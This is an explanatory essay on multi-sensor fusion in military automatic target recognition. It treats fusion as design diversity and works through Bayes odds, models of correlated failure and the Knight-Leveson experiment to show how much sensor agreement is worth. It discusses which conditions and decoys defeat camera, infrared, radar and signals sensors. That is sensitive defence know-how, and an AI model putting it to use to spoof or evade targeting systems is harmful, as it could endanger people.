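# Multi-Sensor Fusion in Automatic Target Recognition as a Form of Design Diversity

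## The sensors, the recognition software and the idea of design diversity

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that assigns a class, such as truck or missile launcher, to an object in sensor data. Defence companies and government laboratories have worked on it since the 1960s, largely because military sensors produce more data than aircrew and image analysts can look through. The textbook *Automatic target recognition* (Schachter, 2020) describes early versions that did little more than find fuzzy bright spots in infrared video or coarse radar images. *Automatic Target Recognition* (Bhanu, 1986), a survey of the field, listed the use of several sensors among the new techniques. This technique, called fusion, combines data, features or decisions from several sensors into one result.

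Fusion can make a system better at finding targets. Its supporters also present it as a safeguard, arguing that sensors based on different physics should not make the same mistake or be fooled by the same trick.

An automatic target recognition system might have to find mobile missile launchers among civilian trucks in a desert. Coalition aircraft had this task in the 1991 Gulf War, when they hunted the trucks from which Iraq fired its Scud ballistic missiles. According to an account published by PBS, aircrews reported destroying around eighty launchers and special operations forces claimed about twenty more, yet it remains impossible to confirm that fixed-wing aircraft destroyed even one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats the official air power survey's finding that most, and possibly all, of the 100 launchers reported struck were decoys, other vehicles or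 objects with Scud-like signatures (the patterns that objects leave in a given sensor's data). Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that United Nations inspectors found that many of the supposed launchers had been fuel trucks or similar vehicles.

According to the PBS account, tanker trucks also had infrared and radar signatures indistinguishable from a launcher's. Infrared and radar sensors rely on quite different physics, yet both made a truck look like a launcher. The episode shows that this mistake is possible, but not how often a current system would make it, because it involved human crews using 1991 sensors.

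### What each sensor type measures

Electro-optical sensors are cameras that record reflected light. They capture outline, colour and surface detail, such as the number of axles on a truck, the deck layout of a ship, or the wing shape and markings of an aircraft. They need light and a clear view. Paint can break up a vehicle's outline, and dark vehicles seen from above tend to merge with shadows.

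Infrared imagers record the heat that objects emit, so they work at night. A vehicle's engine, exhaust pipe, wheels and driveshaft stand out if the vehicle has run recently, so the same truck looks different an hour after it parks. Parts that match the temperature of the ground vanish from the image, which may leave only a few hot patches with no obvious outline. An infrared image is good evidence that an engine has been running but much weaker evidence of what the vehicle is for.

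Radar transmits radio pulses and measures their echoes. The delay gives the distance, a shift in frequency gives the speed towards or away from the radar, and the strength depends on the object's size, shape, material and angle. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes collected as the sensor moves, and it works by day or night and through cloud. The image can clearly show a ship's length or the metal edges of a truck, but not paint or markings. Obstacles can still hide a target. *Multimodal Data Fusion Using Canonical Variates Analysis Confusion Matrix Fusion* describes a trial in which a panel van's radar echo disappeared among the returns from a building and a line of trees, then became easy to pick out again once the van emerged.

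Signals sensors passively receive radio or radar emissions and classify them by frequency, timing and pulse pattern. They identify the transmitter but do not measure the vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries it. Identifying the transmitter can still reveal a lot about the target, since some radars are found on only a few classes of warship or aircraft, and commercial ships broadcast their identity through the Automatic Identification System. But signals sensors cannot classify a target that is not transmitting, such as a launcher whose crew keeps radio silence or a parked fuel truck.

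Each of these instruments measures a physical quantity usually associated with launchers, but none measures whether an object is a launcher. Schachter notes that many military vehicles share a chassis, so no recogniser can tell them apart when only the shared part is visible, and that some military aircraft have commercial counterparts. A second sensor type helps with the tanker problem only if tankers and launchers differ in the quantity it measures.

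### From cue to decision

*Definitions and Performance Measures*, a chapter from another edition of Schachter's textbook, describes the core of an ATR system as a front end that picks out anomalies and a back end that classifies them. A system with several sensors needs more steps. For a truck on a desert road, the steps might be as follows.

1. Cue. A report tells the other sensors where to look or what to expect. Perhaps a signals sensor picks up a military radio and passes its rough position to a camera. The software may also have orders to look for a particular class of target.

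2. Detection. Software searches the image for regions that stand out. One of the simplest tests takes the average brightness inside a small window and subtracts the average of the area around it. On infrared video this finds vehicles warmer than the ground. It misses a launcher colder than its surroundings, unless the engineers use the size of the difference and ignore its sign. A hot patch of earth can also pass the test.

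3. Association. The system decides that the warm patch in the infrared image and the bright echo on the radar concern the same object. Schachter compares this to the way a brain ties a smell and a sight to one plate of fish, and adds that the problem has no single algorithmic solution. On a busy road the software may join the heat of one truck to the echo of another, and everything downstream then describes a vehicle that does not exist.

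4. Classification. A recogniser, meaning the trained model that turns one sensor's data into a class or score, labels the object. It might return "launcher" with a score of 0.9.

5. Fusion. The system combines what the sensors have supplied into one result, usually a report with a location, a class and an estimated probability.

6. Decision. A person or a weapon acts on the report. Schachter wrote in 2020 that virtually all ATR systems left the decision to release a weapon to people. The same book predicts that people will defer to the software once it recognises targets better than they do, and will then be in the loop only for "ethical cover".

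Fusion is fifth in this list for convenience, but in practice it can happen earlier. Data-level fusion, which some engineers call signal-level fusion, merges the raw measurements before detection or classification, for instance by overlaying infrared and visible pixels to make a single image. In feature-level fusion, software first reduces each sensor's data to a set of features, such as length, edge pattern and hot spots, and then gives the combined set to one classifier. In decision-level fusion, the last of the three, each sensor has its own recogniser, and a rule combines their classes or scores into what Thompson (2006), in *Verification of a Decision Level Fusion Algorithm Using a Proven ATR System*, calls "one confident declaration of a target".

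The level of fusion matters in judging the safeguard claim. Data-level and feature-level fusion produce a single result from one classifier, so there are no separate results to compare. Such a system may well be more accurate, because it can use relations between the sensors' data that separate recognisers would discard. But the statement that "radar and infrared both identified a launcher" has a plain meaning only if each sensor had its own recogniser, which produced its own result. A buyer who hears that several sensors confirmed a target should ask at which level the fusion took place.

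### Design diversity

Builders of reliable computers faced a similar problem before ATR engineers did. A spare component protects against a part wearing out but not against a design mistake, because every copy contains the same mistake. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes this in terms of demands, the situations to which a system must respond. If all copies face the same demand and it triggers a design fault, they all fail together. The remedy is design diversity, in which engineers build the redundant channels differently so that one flaw does not defeat them all.

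*Tolerance of Design Faults*, by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, traces design diversity to Dionysius Lardner's nineteenth-century analysis of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers, and its modern form to the 1970s. Two schemes from that decade are still the standard examples. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to one specification, the computer runs them all, and a voting rule picks the output. In a recovery block, the computer runs one program, tests its result, and turns to an alternative program if the result fails. The flight control computers of the Airbus A320 use a related arrangement. Each contains two differently designed programs that compute the same command. If their results diverge, the computer disconnects its own output and another computer takes over.

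Both programs in an Airbus computer receive the same inputs. If an input is false, both can process it correctly and produce the same wrong command. Using separately written programs for the same task protects only partly against programming mistakes, since experiments have shown that such programs do not fail independently. It does not protect against a false reading that every program receives.

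Littlewood and colleagues define functional diversity as giving a critical function to subsystems that differ as much as possible in their principles of action, inputs and technology. Their example is an aircraft with several instruments that estimate its speed or altitude from different physical principles. The vocabulary varies between industries. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, written in 1994 for the US nuclear regulator, distinguishes human, design, software, functional, signal and equipment diversity. There, "signal diversity" means sensing different quantities, and "functional diversity" means using systems that perform different physical functions, such as two different ways of cooling a reactor. For targeting, the definition from Littlewood and colleagues is the suitable one.

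Two rival recognisers that process the same infrared video thus provide software diversity. Pairing an infrared imager with SAR provides functional diversity, at least at the point where the measurements enter the system. Beyond that point, the channels may share much, including code, training data and the people who labelled it. Similarly, Preckshot notes that two suppliers can relabel and sell the same circuit board from a single manufacturer. Counting the differences does not settle whether a system has enough diversity. Sixteen years after Preckshot's method appeared, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* was still addressing the question "how much diversity is enough?"

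The comparison with reactors is limited because a false alarm in targeting can harm civilians. In a reactor, any one of several measured quantities can start a protective action, even if the others fail to show the danger. Diverse sensors there protect against a missed emergency, and a needless shutdown is the lesser harm. In targeting, diverse sensors protect the driver of a fuel truck only if the sensors must agree before the system reports a launcher. If any one sensor is enough, each extra sensor adds another chance of mistaking the truck for a launcher. However, requiring agreement means the system will miss more real launchers.

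### What supporters claim

The abstract of *Multisensor Fusion*, a chapter in Schachter's textbook, credits fusion with "robustness to sensor failure, degraded atmosphere, decoys, camouflage, and jamming". Most of these problems can make a system miss a real target. Fog can block a camera's view while radar still works, camouflage hides a vehicle, and jamming overwhelms a radar or receiver with noise. Only decoys typically cause a system to report a target that is not there, and an enemy uses them deliberately. The list does not include mistaking an ordinary truck for a target when nobody is trying to deceive the system. Schachter also notes that predators combine sight, hearing and smell. This is a sensible argument that several senses improve hunting, but it provides little evidence that they help a predator avoid attacking the wrong animal.

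In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Arkin makes a humanitarian argument for armed robots. He gives six reasons why they may one day behave better in battle than soldiers, and two of them concern sensing. Robots will carry a broader range of sensors than a person has, including electro-optics, SAR, wall-penetrating radar, and acoustic and seismic devices. They will also integrate more information from more sources, far faster than a person could, before they use lethal force. Another reason is that robots need not share the human tendency, under stress, to fit new evidence to existing beliefs. Arkin regards this tendency as one likely factor in the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988.

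Arkin's argument is about what machines could become, and his paper lists "daunting problems" still to be solved, including how to build perception software good enough to tell combatants from noncombatants. More sources help with that only if they contain information that distinguishes the two groups, and a fast system can integrate misleading signatures as quickly as good ones. The record of AI targeting in use offers the argument little support so far. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. However, that finding covers the whole programme and does not isolate the effect of combining sensors.

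Both versions of the claim conflate two kinds of protection. One is against misidentification, in which the system assigns the wrong class to an object although nobody is trying to deceive it. The other is against spoofing, in which somebody deliberately causes a sensor or recogniser to give a false output.

Ordinary traffic, such as a fuel truck on its delivery round, may sometimes resemble a launcher to every sensor at once. Testers can estimate how often this happens by driving enough ordinary trucks past the sensors, provided that the trucks, weather and roads match those the system will encounter. No amount of data on civilian traffic would let them estimate how often a dummy launcher will pass as a real one, because that depends on its builders' knowledge and budget. The builders choose which signatures to copy and can improve the dummy after each failure.

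A sensor that helps distinguish launchers from ordinary trucks may do little to expose dummies, and vice versa. A signals sensor could rule out many fuel trucks, because they do not transmit a launch crew's radio traffic, but still mistake a dummy with a cheap transmitter for a launcher. An infrared sensor could expose a wooden dummy that has no heat source but may deceive a camera, so a demonstration against such dummies would go well. The same system might still report a real tanker as a launcher, because a tanker has a hot engine and a long metal body.

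## Calculating what agreement between two sensors is worth

A targeting system that requires two sensors to agree will still sometimes report a fuel truck as a launcher. How often depends on how many trucks there are for each launcher, how often each sensor mistakes a truck for a launcher, and how often both sensors make that mistake about the same truck. Testers can estimate each sensor's error rate by testing it alone. Joint errors are rarer and harder to count. Testers can instead calculate their frequency from the individual error rates by assuming that the sensors err independently, but that assumption may not hold.

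Suppose a desert road carries 100 trucks for every launcher. A radar and an infrared imager monitor the road, each with its own recogniser. Each recogniser labels a launcher correctly 90% of the time and mistakes a truck for a launcher 5% of the time. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write P(report | launcher) for the probability that a sensor reports "launcher" if the object is a launcher, and P(launcher | report) for the probability that the object is a launcher if the sensor reports one. People easily confuse the two. The first is 90% here. An operator needs the second, and Bayes' rule gives it:

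P(launcher | report) = P(report | launcher) × P(launcher) / P(report)

P(truck | report) = P(report | truck) × P(truck) / P(report)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(report) and leaves a rule about odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report | launcher) / P(report | truck)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the object is a launcher than if it is a truck. Here it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds start at 1 to 100 and rise to 18 to 100, which is a probability of 18/118, or about 15%. Counting vehicles gives the same answer. Out of 100 launchers and 10,000 trucks, the sensor reports 90 of the launchers and 500 of the trucks as launchers, so most of its 590 launcher reports are false and only about 15% are correct.

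This result depends heavily on the ratio of launchers to trucks in the traffic. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the same sensor's reports would be right 95% of the time. A supplier could truthfully quote that figure, but it would be of little use for judging how far to trust a report on the road.

Now suppose both sensors report a launcher. The probability of both reports, if the object is a launcher, is

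P(both report | launcher) = P(first reports | launcher) × P(second reports | launcher, and first has reported)

and the same holds for trucks. The sensors have conditional independence if, given what the object really is, the first sensor's report has no bearing on the second's. The last factor then reduces to P(second reports | launcher), and the likelihood ratio for the pair is the product of the two separate ratios. Without conditional independence, multiplying them gives the right answer only by coincidence, when the dependence among launchers happens to cancel the dependence among trucks.

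If the two sensors' reports are conditionally independent given the vehicle type, the likelihood ratio when both report a launcher is 18 × 18 = 324. The odds that the vehicle is a launcher become 324 to 100, a probability of about 76%. Both sensors report a launcher for 81 of the 100 launchers and 25 of the 10,000 trucks.

Two sensors' reports can be conditionally independent and still be related. The second sensor reports about 6% of all vehicles as launchers, but about 18% of those that the first sensor reported as launchers, because more of those really are launchers. So a demonstration in which the sensors usually agree is no evidence for or against conditional independence. To test for it, testers need to check whether, among trucks alone, the second sensor errs more often on those that the first got wrong.

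### Why separately built channels err together

There is a general reason to expect that it will. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, set it out for computer programs. They imagined a population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. If someone picks two programs at random and runs both on x, the probability that both fail is θ(x)², since the choice of one program has no influence on the choice of the other. Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the average of θ². The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

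P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Under independence, only the first term would remain. The second term is a variance, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Seeing one coin land tails makes the second condition more likely, which makes the other coin more likely to land tails too.

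The effect is small for the coins because the two conditions are similar. It is much larger when failures are concentrated in a few cases. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. A program chosen at random fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together about 3 times in 100,000, but in this example they do so about 370 times.

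The same algebra applies to sensors if θ stands for the probability that a sensor mistakes the truck in a given scene for a launcher. Suppose that 10% of truck scenes are hard, with a 41% error rate, and the rest are easy, with a 1% error rate. The average is still 5%, so tests that report only each sensor's overall error rate would give the same results as before. If the same scenes are hard for both sensors, the variance of θ is 0.1 × 0.36² + 0.9 × 0.04² = 0.0144. The probability of a joint false identification, in which both sensors call the same truck a launcher, is then 0.0025 + 0.0144 = 0.0169, or 1.69%, compared with 0.25% under independence.

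The first sensor mistakes 500 of 10,000 trucks for launchers, and 410 of those 500 are in hard scenes. The second sensor errs on 41% of the 410, so it repeats about 34% of all the first sensor's mistakes, compared with 5% if the two erred independently. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds of a launcher by about 2.7 instead of 18. Both sensors report a launcher for 81 actual launchers and 169 trucks, so when they agree, the probability of a launcher is about 32%. Software that multiplied the two likelihood ratios as if the errors were independent would show the operator 76%.

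These calculations assume that hits stay independent, meaning that whether one sensor recognises a real launcher has no bearing on whether the other does. This assumption matters much less than how strongly the sensors' errors on trucks are related. If their misses were as strongly related as their mistakes about trucks, the probability of a launcher would rise only from 32% to 33%.

### When different scenes are hard

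Eckhardt and Lee's model gives both programs the same difficulty function, which is pessimistic for sensors that measure different things. Littlewood and Miller later generalised it by letting each program come from a different development method with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

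The covariance is positive if scenes that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, joint failures are rarer than they would be if A and B failed independently.

Suppose that each sensor finds 10% of truck scenes hard but no scene is hard for both. In the 20% of scenes that are hard for one sensor, both err with probability 0.41 × 0.01. In the other 80%, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01. The overall probability that both err is therefore 0.0009, or 0.09%, and the covariance of their errors is 0.0009 − 0.0025 = −0.0016. Both sensors now mistake only 9 trucks in 10,000 for launchers, so when both report a launcher, the probability that it is one rises to about 90%.

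Between these extremes, the result depends on the overlap. If the hard scenes for one sensor were independent of those for the other, 1% of all scenes would be hard for both, and the joint false identification rate would be exactly 0.25%. Each additional percentage point of overlap adds 0.16 percentage points to that rate.

| Scenes hard for both sensors | Joint false identification | Trucks reported by both, per 10,000 | Probability of a launcher | Error correlation |
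|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09% | 9 | 90% | −0.03 |
| 1% (overlap by chance) | 0.25% | 25 | 76% | 0 |
| 5% (half of each sensor's hard scenes) | 0.89% | 89 | 48% | 0.13 |
| 10% (all of them) | 1.69% | 169 | 32% | 0.30 |

Each sensor has a 5% error rate in every row, so the 76% figure depends on a specific claim about the overlap. A supplier who uses the figure should be able to support that claim. Physics determines which scenes are hard for each sensor, but some scenes may be hard for both, even when the instruments are quite different.

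Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, consider a case close to that of two sensors, in which a reactor has one protection channel that monitors temperature and another that monitors pressure. They argue that some emergencies are harder than others for the builders of both channels, so engineers cannot assume that the channels fail independently, and positively correlated failures are likely. The argument is theoretical and does not establish the size of the correlation. The three authors still regard measuring different quantities as an effective way to pursue reliability, but they object to reliability claims that assume independence without demonstrating it.

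A negative covariance needs at least as much evidence. In their survey, Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted programming errors. Littlewood and colleagues call this case rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Sensors offer at least a physical argument for one, since darkness stops a camera from working but doesn't affect radar, though this example mostly concerns missed targets. A supplier who claims the 90% figure would need to show that the trucks that look like launchers on radar look like trucks in infrared.

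Sorting scenes into hard and easy can also hide shared error. For two particular channels, the survey splits the excess of joint failures over the independent prediction into two parts. One comes from differences between classes of cases, and the other from the channels failing together within a class. The truck calculation includes only the first, because it treats the sensors as independent within the hard scenes. Suppose instead that the radar and the infrared imager misidentify trucks in exactly the same 41% of hard scenes, perhaps because those scenes all contain tankers of one type. Joint false identification is then about 4.1%, and when the sensors agree, the probability of a launcher is only 16%, barely more than after a single report. Multiplying the error rates within each class and adding up the results usually gives a lower limit on joint error, and the true rate may be well above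 it.

### Error correlation

Error correlation puts the overlap into a single number from −1 to 1, written ρ. To calculate it, score each sensor 1 on a truck that it mistakes for a launcher and 0 on any other truck, and take the ordinary correlation of the two columns of scores. If both sensors have error rate p, this gives

P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.05, p(1 − p) is 0.0475. When the same scenes are hard for both sensors, ρ is 0.0144 / 0.0475, or about 0.30. When no scene is hard for both, ρ is about −0.03. If the sensors have different error rates, p² becomes the product of the two rates, and p(1 − p) becomes the square root of the product of the two sensors' p(1 − p) values.

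A correlation of 0.30, which would count as modest in many fields, makes joint errors almost seven times as common here as they would be under independence. Even a correlation of 0.10 would lower the probability of a launcher from 76% to 53%. The effect on joint errors is larger for better sensors. If each sensor erred on only 1% of trucks, a correlation of 0.30 would make joint errors about 31 times as common. Two very accurate sensors would still be safer than two mediocre ones, but assuming independence would underestimate their joint errors by a larger factor.

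The correlation between the two sensors' errors can be much more positive than negative. If each sensor errs 5% of the time, the correlation cannot fall below about −0.05, because at that value the joint error rate is zero. It can rise as high as 1, where the second sensor is wrong whenever the first is.

The measured correlation depends on the mix of scenes. In a trial that used only easy scenes, both sensors would err independently 1% of the time, and the measured correlation would be zero. The same pair would show a correlation of 0.30 on a road where a tenth of the scenes were hard. A trial with equal numbers of trucks and launchers would also hide the effect of correlation. Agreement would be right 99.7% of the time under independence and 98% of the time with a correlation of 0.30. Few people would notice that difference in a trial report, but on the road the same change in correlation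 would lower the figure from 76% to 32%.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

These models show how separately built channels can fail together, but not how often they do. Knight and Leveson described the best-known test in the mid-1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each program was part of a simplified missile defence system, and had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether they showed a threat that called for an interceptor.

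Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values was wrong.

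Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on only about 127 cases. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

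Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. Others overlooked one way three points can lie on a straight line. That oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Working at different universities did not prevent shared faults, since those that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

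Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied, and that the result might or might not extend to others. They did not conclude that redundancy was useless, and it helped in their own experiment. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, note that pairs of programs in that experiment failed together far more often than independence would predict, but far less often than an average single program failed.

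The experiment drew sustained criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and from his former students Michael Lyu, Mark Joseph and John Kelly. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked casually instead of following the disciplined process that N-version programming requires. They called 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software and thought the problem too small to leave room for diversity. They also cited a later UCLA study that had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance.

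Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, far lower than any rate published for the UCLA experiments, so their process could hardly have been worse than UCLA's. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance cases, which only determined whether a program entered the experiment. The UCLA specification was longer partly because it dictated algorithms, which leaves programmers less freedom to differ. Above all, the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, and two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input.

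The reply is more convincing on independence than on the quality of the process. The critics had conjectured that better methods would remove most of the shared faults, but they had no measurements of coincident failures to support this. A NASA project had produced 20 programs at four universities with a method closely related to UCLA's. A group that included Kelly, one of the critics, tested these programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. However, student programs of a few hundred lines are a poor guide to the size of the correlation in an industrial system.

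One objection, made by Joseph, is especially relevant to target recognition. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors, since versions that fail in different ways will disagree and expose the problem. This argument has some force when a program produces 241 values, but none when a recogniser chooses between "launcher" and "not a launcher". There is then only one way to be wrong about a truck, so two sensors that are both wrong always agree. A recogniser with many classes has some protection, since two wrong sensors might disagree, with one classifying the truck as a launcher and the other as a tank.

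Two recent studies repeated the test with AI systems as the programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used the same missile defence problem and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200-case screen, written by five families of coding agents in three programming languages. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same cases, giving an error correlation of 1. Many of these programs had made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

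Even so, majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting did little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve language models on 224 problems. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Failures coincided more strongly on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed than on ordinary inputs. This suggests that testing sensors only on ordinary traffic could underestimate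 their shared error.

Every program in these experiments received the same input, whereas radar and infrared recognisers receive different measurements. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate the correlation between two sensors, which could well be lower. However, they show that using separate teams, languages and even AI models does not justify assuming zero correlation. Correlations that researchers have measured between neural networks are closer to the case of two recognisers.

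### Requiring both sensors or accepting either

So far the system has reported a launcher only when both sensors did. It could instead report one when either sensor does, or use a third sensor and take a majority vote. The table compares these rules for 100 launchers and 10,000 trucks, assuming the third sensor has the same error rates as the first two.

| Rule | Launchers reported | Trucks reported, errors independent | Trucks reported, same scenes hard |
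|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90 | 500 | 500 |
| Both must agree | 81 | 25 | 169 |
| Either is enough | 99 | 975 | 831 |
| Two of three must agree | 97 | 73 | 369 |

Requiring agreement cuts false identifications but raises the number of missed launchers from 10 to 19. Accepting either report cuts the misses to 1 but nearly doubles the number of trucks reported. If errors are independent, a report under the either-sensor rule has only a 9% probability of being right, compared with 15% for a single sensor. Claims that adding a sensor "improves detection" and "reduces false alarms" may therefore both be true of the same hardware, but only under different rules, because neither two-sensor rule can do both while the recognisers' thresholds are fixed.

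Requiring both sensors to agree misses 9 more launchers than using one sensor but falsely reports 475 fewer trucks, or about 53 fewer for each additional launcher missed. If the same scenes are hard for both sensors, the reduction is only 331 trucks, or about 37 per launcher. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what follows a report. The either-sensor rule may be sensible if an analyst simply takes another look, but its 975 falsely reported trucks would be intolerable if a weapon follows.

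Shared difficulty affects the two rules in opposite ways. When the sensors err on the same trucks, requiring agreement removes fewer mistakes, and accepting either report adds fewer. When they miss the same launchers, the either-sensor rule misses more launchers and the agreement rule misses fewer. If misses had a correlation of 0.30, the either-sensor rule would miss about 4 launchers in 100 instead of 1, and the agreement rule would miss 16 instead of 19. A correlation measured on launchers is therefore of little use for estimating the risk to trucks. A trial in which every vehicle is a real target could show that two sensors rarely miss the same launcher, but it would contain no false identifications.

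If the three sensors' errors are independent, the majority rule finds 97 launchers and reports only 73 trucks, which beats a single sensor on both counts. If the same scenes are hard for all three sensors, the rule still finds 97 launchers but reports 369 trucks, compared with 500 for a single sensor. Most of the reduction in reported trucks therefore depends on the errors being independent.

A system that requires agreement also needs a rule for what to do when the sensors disagree. Knight and Leveson describe an early system in which Swedish railway signals turned red, the safe response, if two programs gave different results. Holding fire is the nearest equivalent for a weapon. It protects the truck driver, but a launcher that the system fails to report may fire its missile. With independent errors, the sensors would disagree about 18 of the 100 launchers and 950 of the 10,000 trucks.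 Only about 2% of the disputed vehicles would be launchers, so treating a disagreement as a weaker positive report would be a serious mistake.

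## Choosing sensors that fail for different physical reasons

The value of agreement between two sensors depends on how often the same scenes are difficult for both, and much of that follows from physics. A buyer choosing a pair can list what makes each sensor err and check whether the same cause would affect the other. The number of sensors is a poor guide to the value of their agreement. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) argue that engineers of self-driving vehicles should judge redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers. Their formula for pooling sensors gives some credit for each added sensor, but they warn that the result is not a probability and that conditions which degrade several sensors at once need separate modelling.

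The table compares seven natural causes of error. One of them, thermal crossover, occurs when a vehicle and the ground around it emit equal amounts of infrared radiation, typically around sunrise and sunset. The vehicle then fades from the infrared image.

| Cause | Electro-optical camera | Infrared imager | SAR | Signals sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Severe | No effect | No effect | No effect |
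| Cloud and thick fog | Severe | Severe, though it copes with some haze and smoke | Slight | Slight |
| Thermal crossover | No effect | Severe | No effect | No effect |
| Viewing angle | Can hide length, axles or load | Same as the camera | Changes which metal edges return an echo | A directional antenna may point away |
| Range | Detail shrinks | Detail shrinks | Resolution holds, but echoes weaken | Signal weakens and position becomes vaguer |
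| Occlusion | Walls, trees, canvas | Walls, trees, canvas | Walls, hills and dense trees, but not dry canvas | Hills and buildings weaken the signal |
| Look-alike vehicles | Similar outline | Similar outline and hot spots | Similar size and metal structure | Helps only if the vehicles transmit different signals |

Darkness, cloud and thermal crossover mostly remove the image, and a recogniser is unlikely to mistake a truck for a launcher if it has no image of the truck. The other four causes are more likely to produce a false identification because they leave an image without enough detail to distinguish the two. A pair of sensors in which neither darkness nor cloud disables both will work for more hours of the year and miss fewer launchers, but it may do little to protect the driver of a fuel truck from such a misidentification.

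It could even make the driver's position worse, depending on what the system does when one sensor drops out. Suppose cloud blinds the camera in a system that normally requires camera and radar to agree. The system can stop reporting launchers until the cloud clears, or it can rely on the radar alone. If it relies on the radar, the supplier could still truthfully describe the product as a two-sensor system, but with the invented error rates used earlier, its reports would be right about 15% of the time, compared with 76% for two sensors that err independently.

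### Optical with infrared

Pairing a camera with an infrared imager is the most common choice and the least diverse of those considered here. The camera fails in darkness, while the infrared imager fails during thermal crossover. Paint that breaks up a truck's outline in a photograph may also have little effect on its heat signature. However, crossover tends to occur when the light is poor and shadows are long, so the two causes of failure overlap somewhat in time.

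Most of the other causes affect both instruments in the same way. Both need a clear line of sight, so cloud, a wall or a canvas cover can block both. Manufacturers often put them in the same turret, sometimes behind the same window or front optics. Both instruments then view the truck from the same point at the same moment, so if one has an end-on view, the other does too. Vibration, a dirty window or a turret pointing error can spoil both images.

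Range is another shared weakness. Kahler and Blasch, in *Predicted Radar/Optical Feature Fusion Gains For Target Identification* (2010), give the relation for both kinds of imager:

width covered by one pixel = (field of view / number of pixels) × range

The paper's example camera has a 2.25-degree field of view and is 640 pixels across, so one pixel covers about 0.6 metres at 10 kilometres and 3 metres at 50. The infrared imager has a narrower view, and its pixels cover about 0.4 and 2 metres at those distances. The paper also reproduces a rating scale that links resolution to what an image reveals. A visible image can separate wheeled from tracked vehicles at a resolution of 1.2 to 2.5 metres, but identifying a missile mount takes 0.2 to 0.4 metres. At 10 kilometres, the camera could therefore show that a vehicle has wheels but not whether it can carry a missile. Beyond that distance, the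 infrared image also lacks the detail needed to identify a missile mount.

When the images show too little detail, both recognisers have to rely on the vehicle's outline. An infrared image also shows hot spots, but a tanker's engine and exhaust may be in much the same places as a launcher's. If both recognisers respond to a long body on several axles, they are relying on the same misleading feature.

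### Optical or infrared with radar

Darkness and cloud degrade a camera's images but not SAR's, so pairing the two sensors guards against both conditions. The pairing also largely guards against long range, because SAR keeps its resolution at a distance. Its resolution along the line of sight is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the radar transmits. A radar with a bandwidth of 500 megahertz resolves 0.3 metres whether a truck is 10 or 50 kilometres away. Resolution across the line of sight also stays the same, provided that the aircraft collects echoes over the same span of angles.

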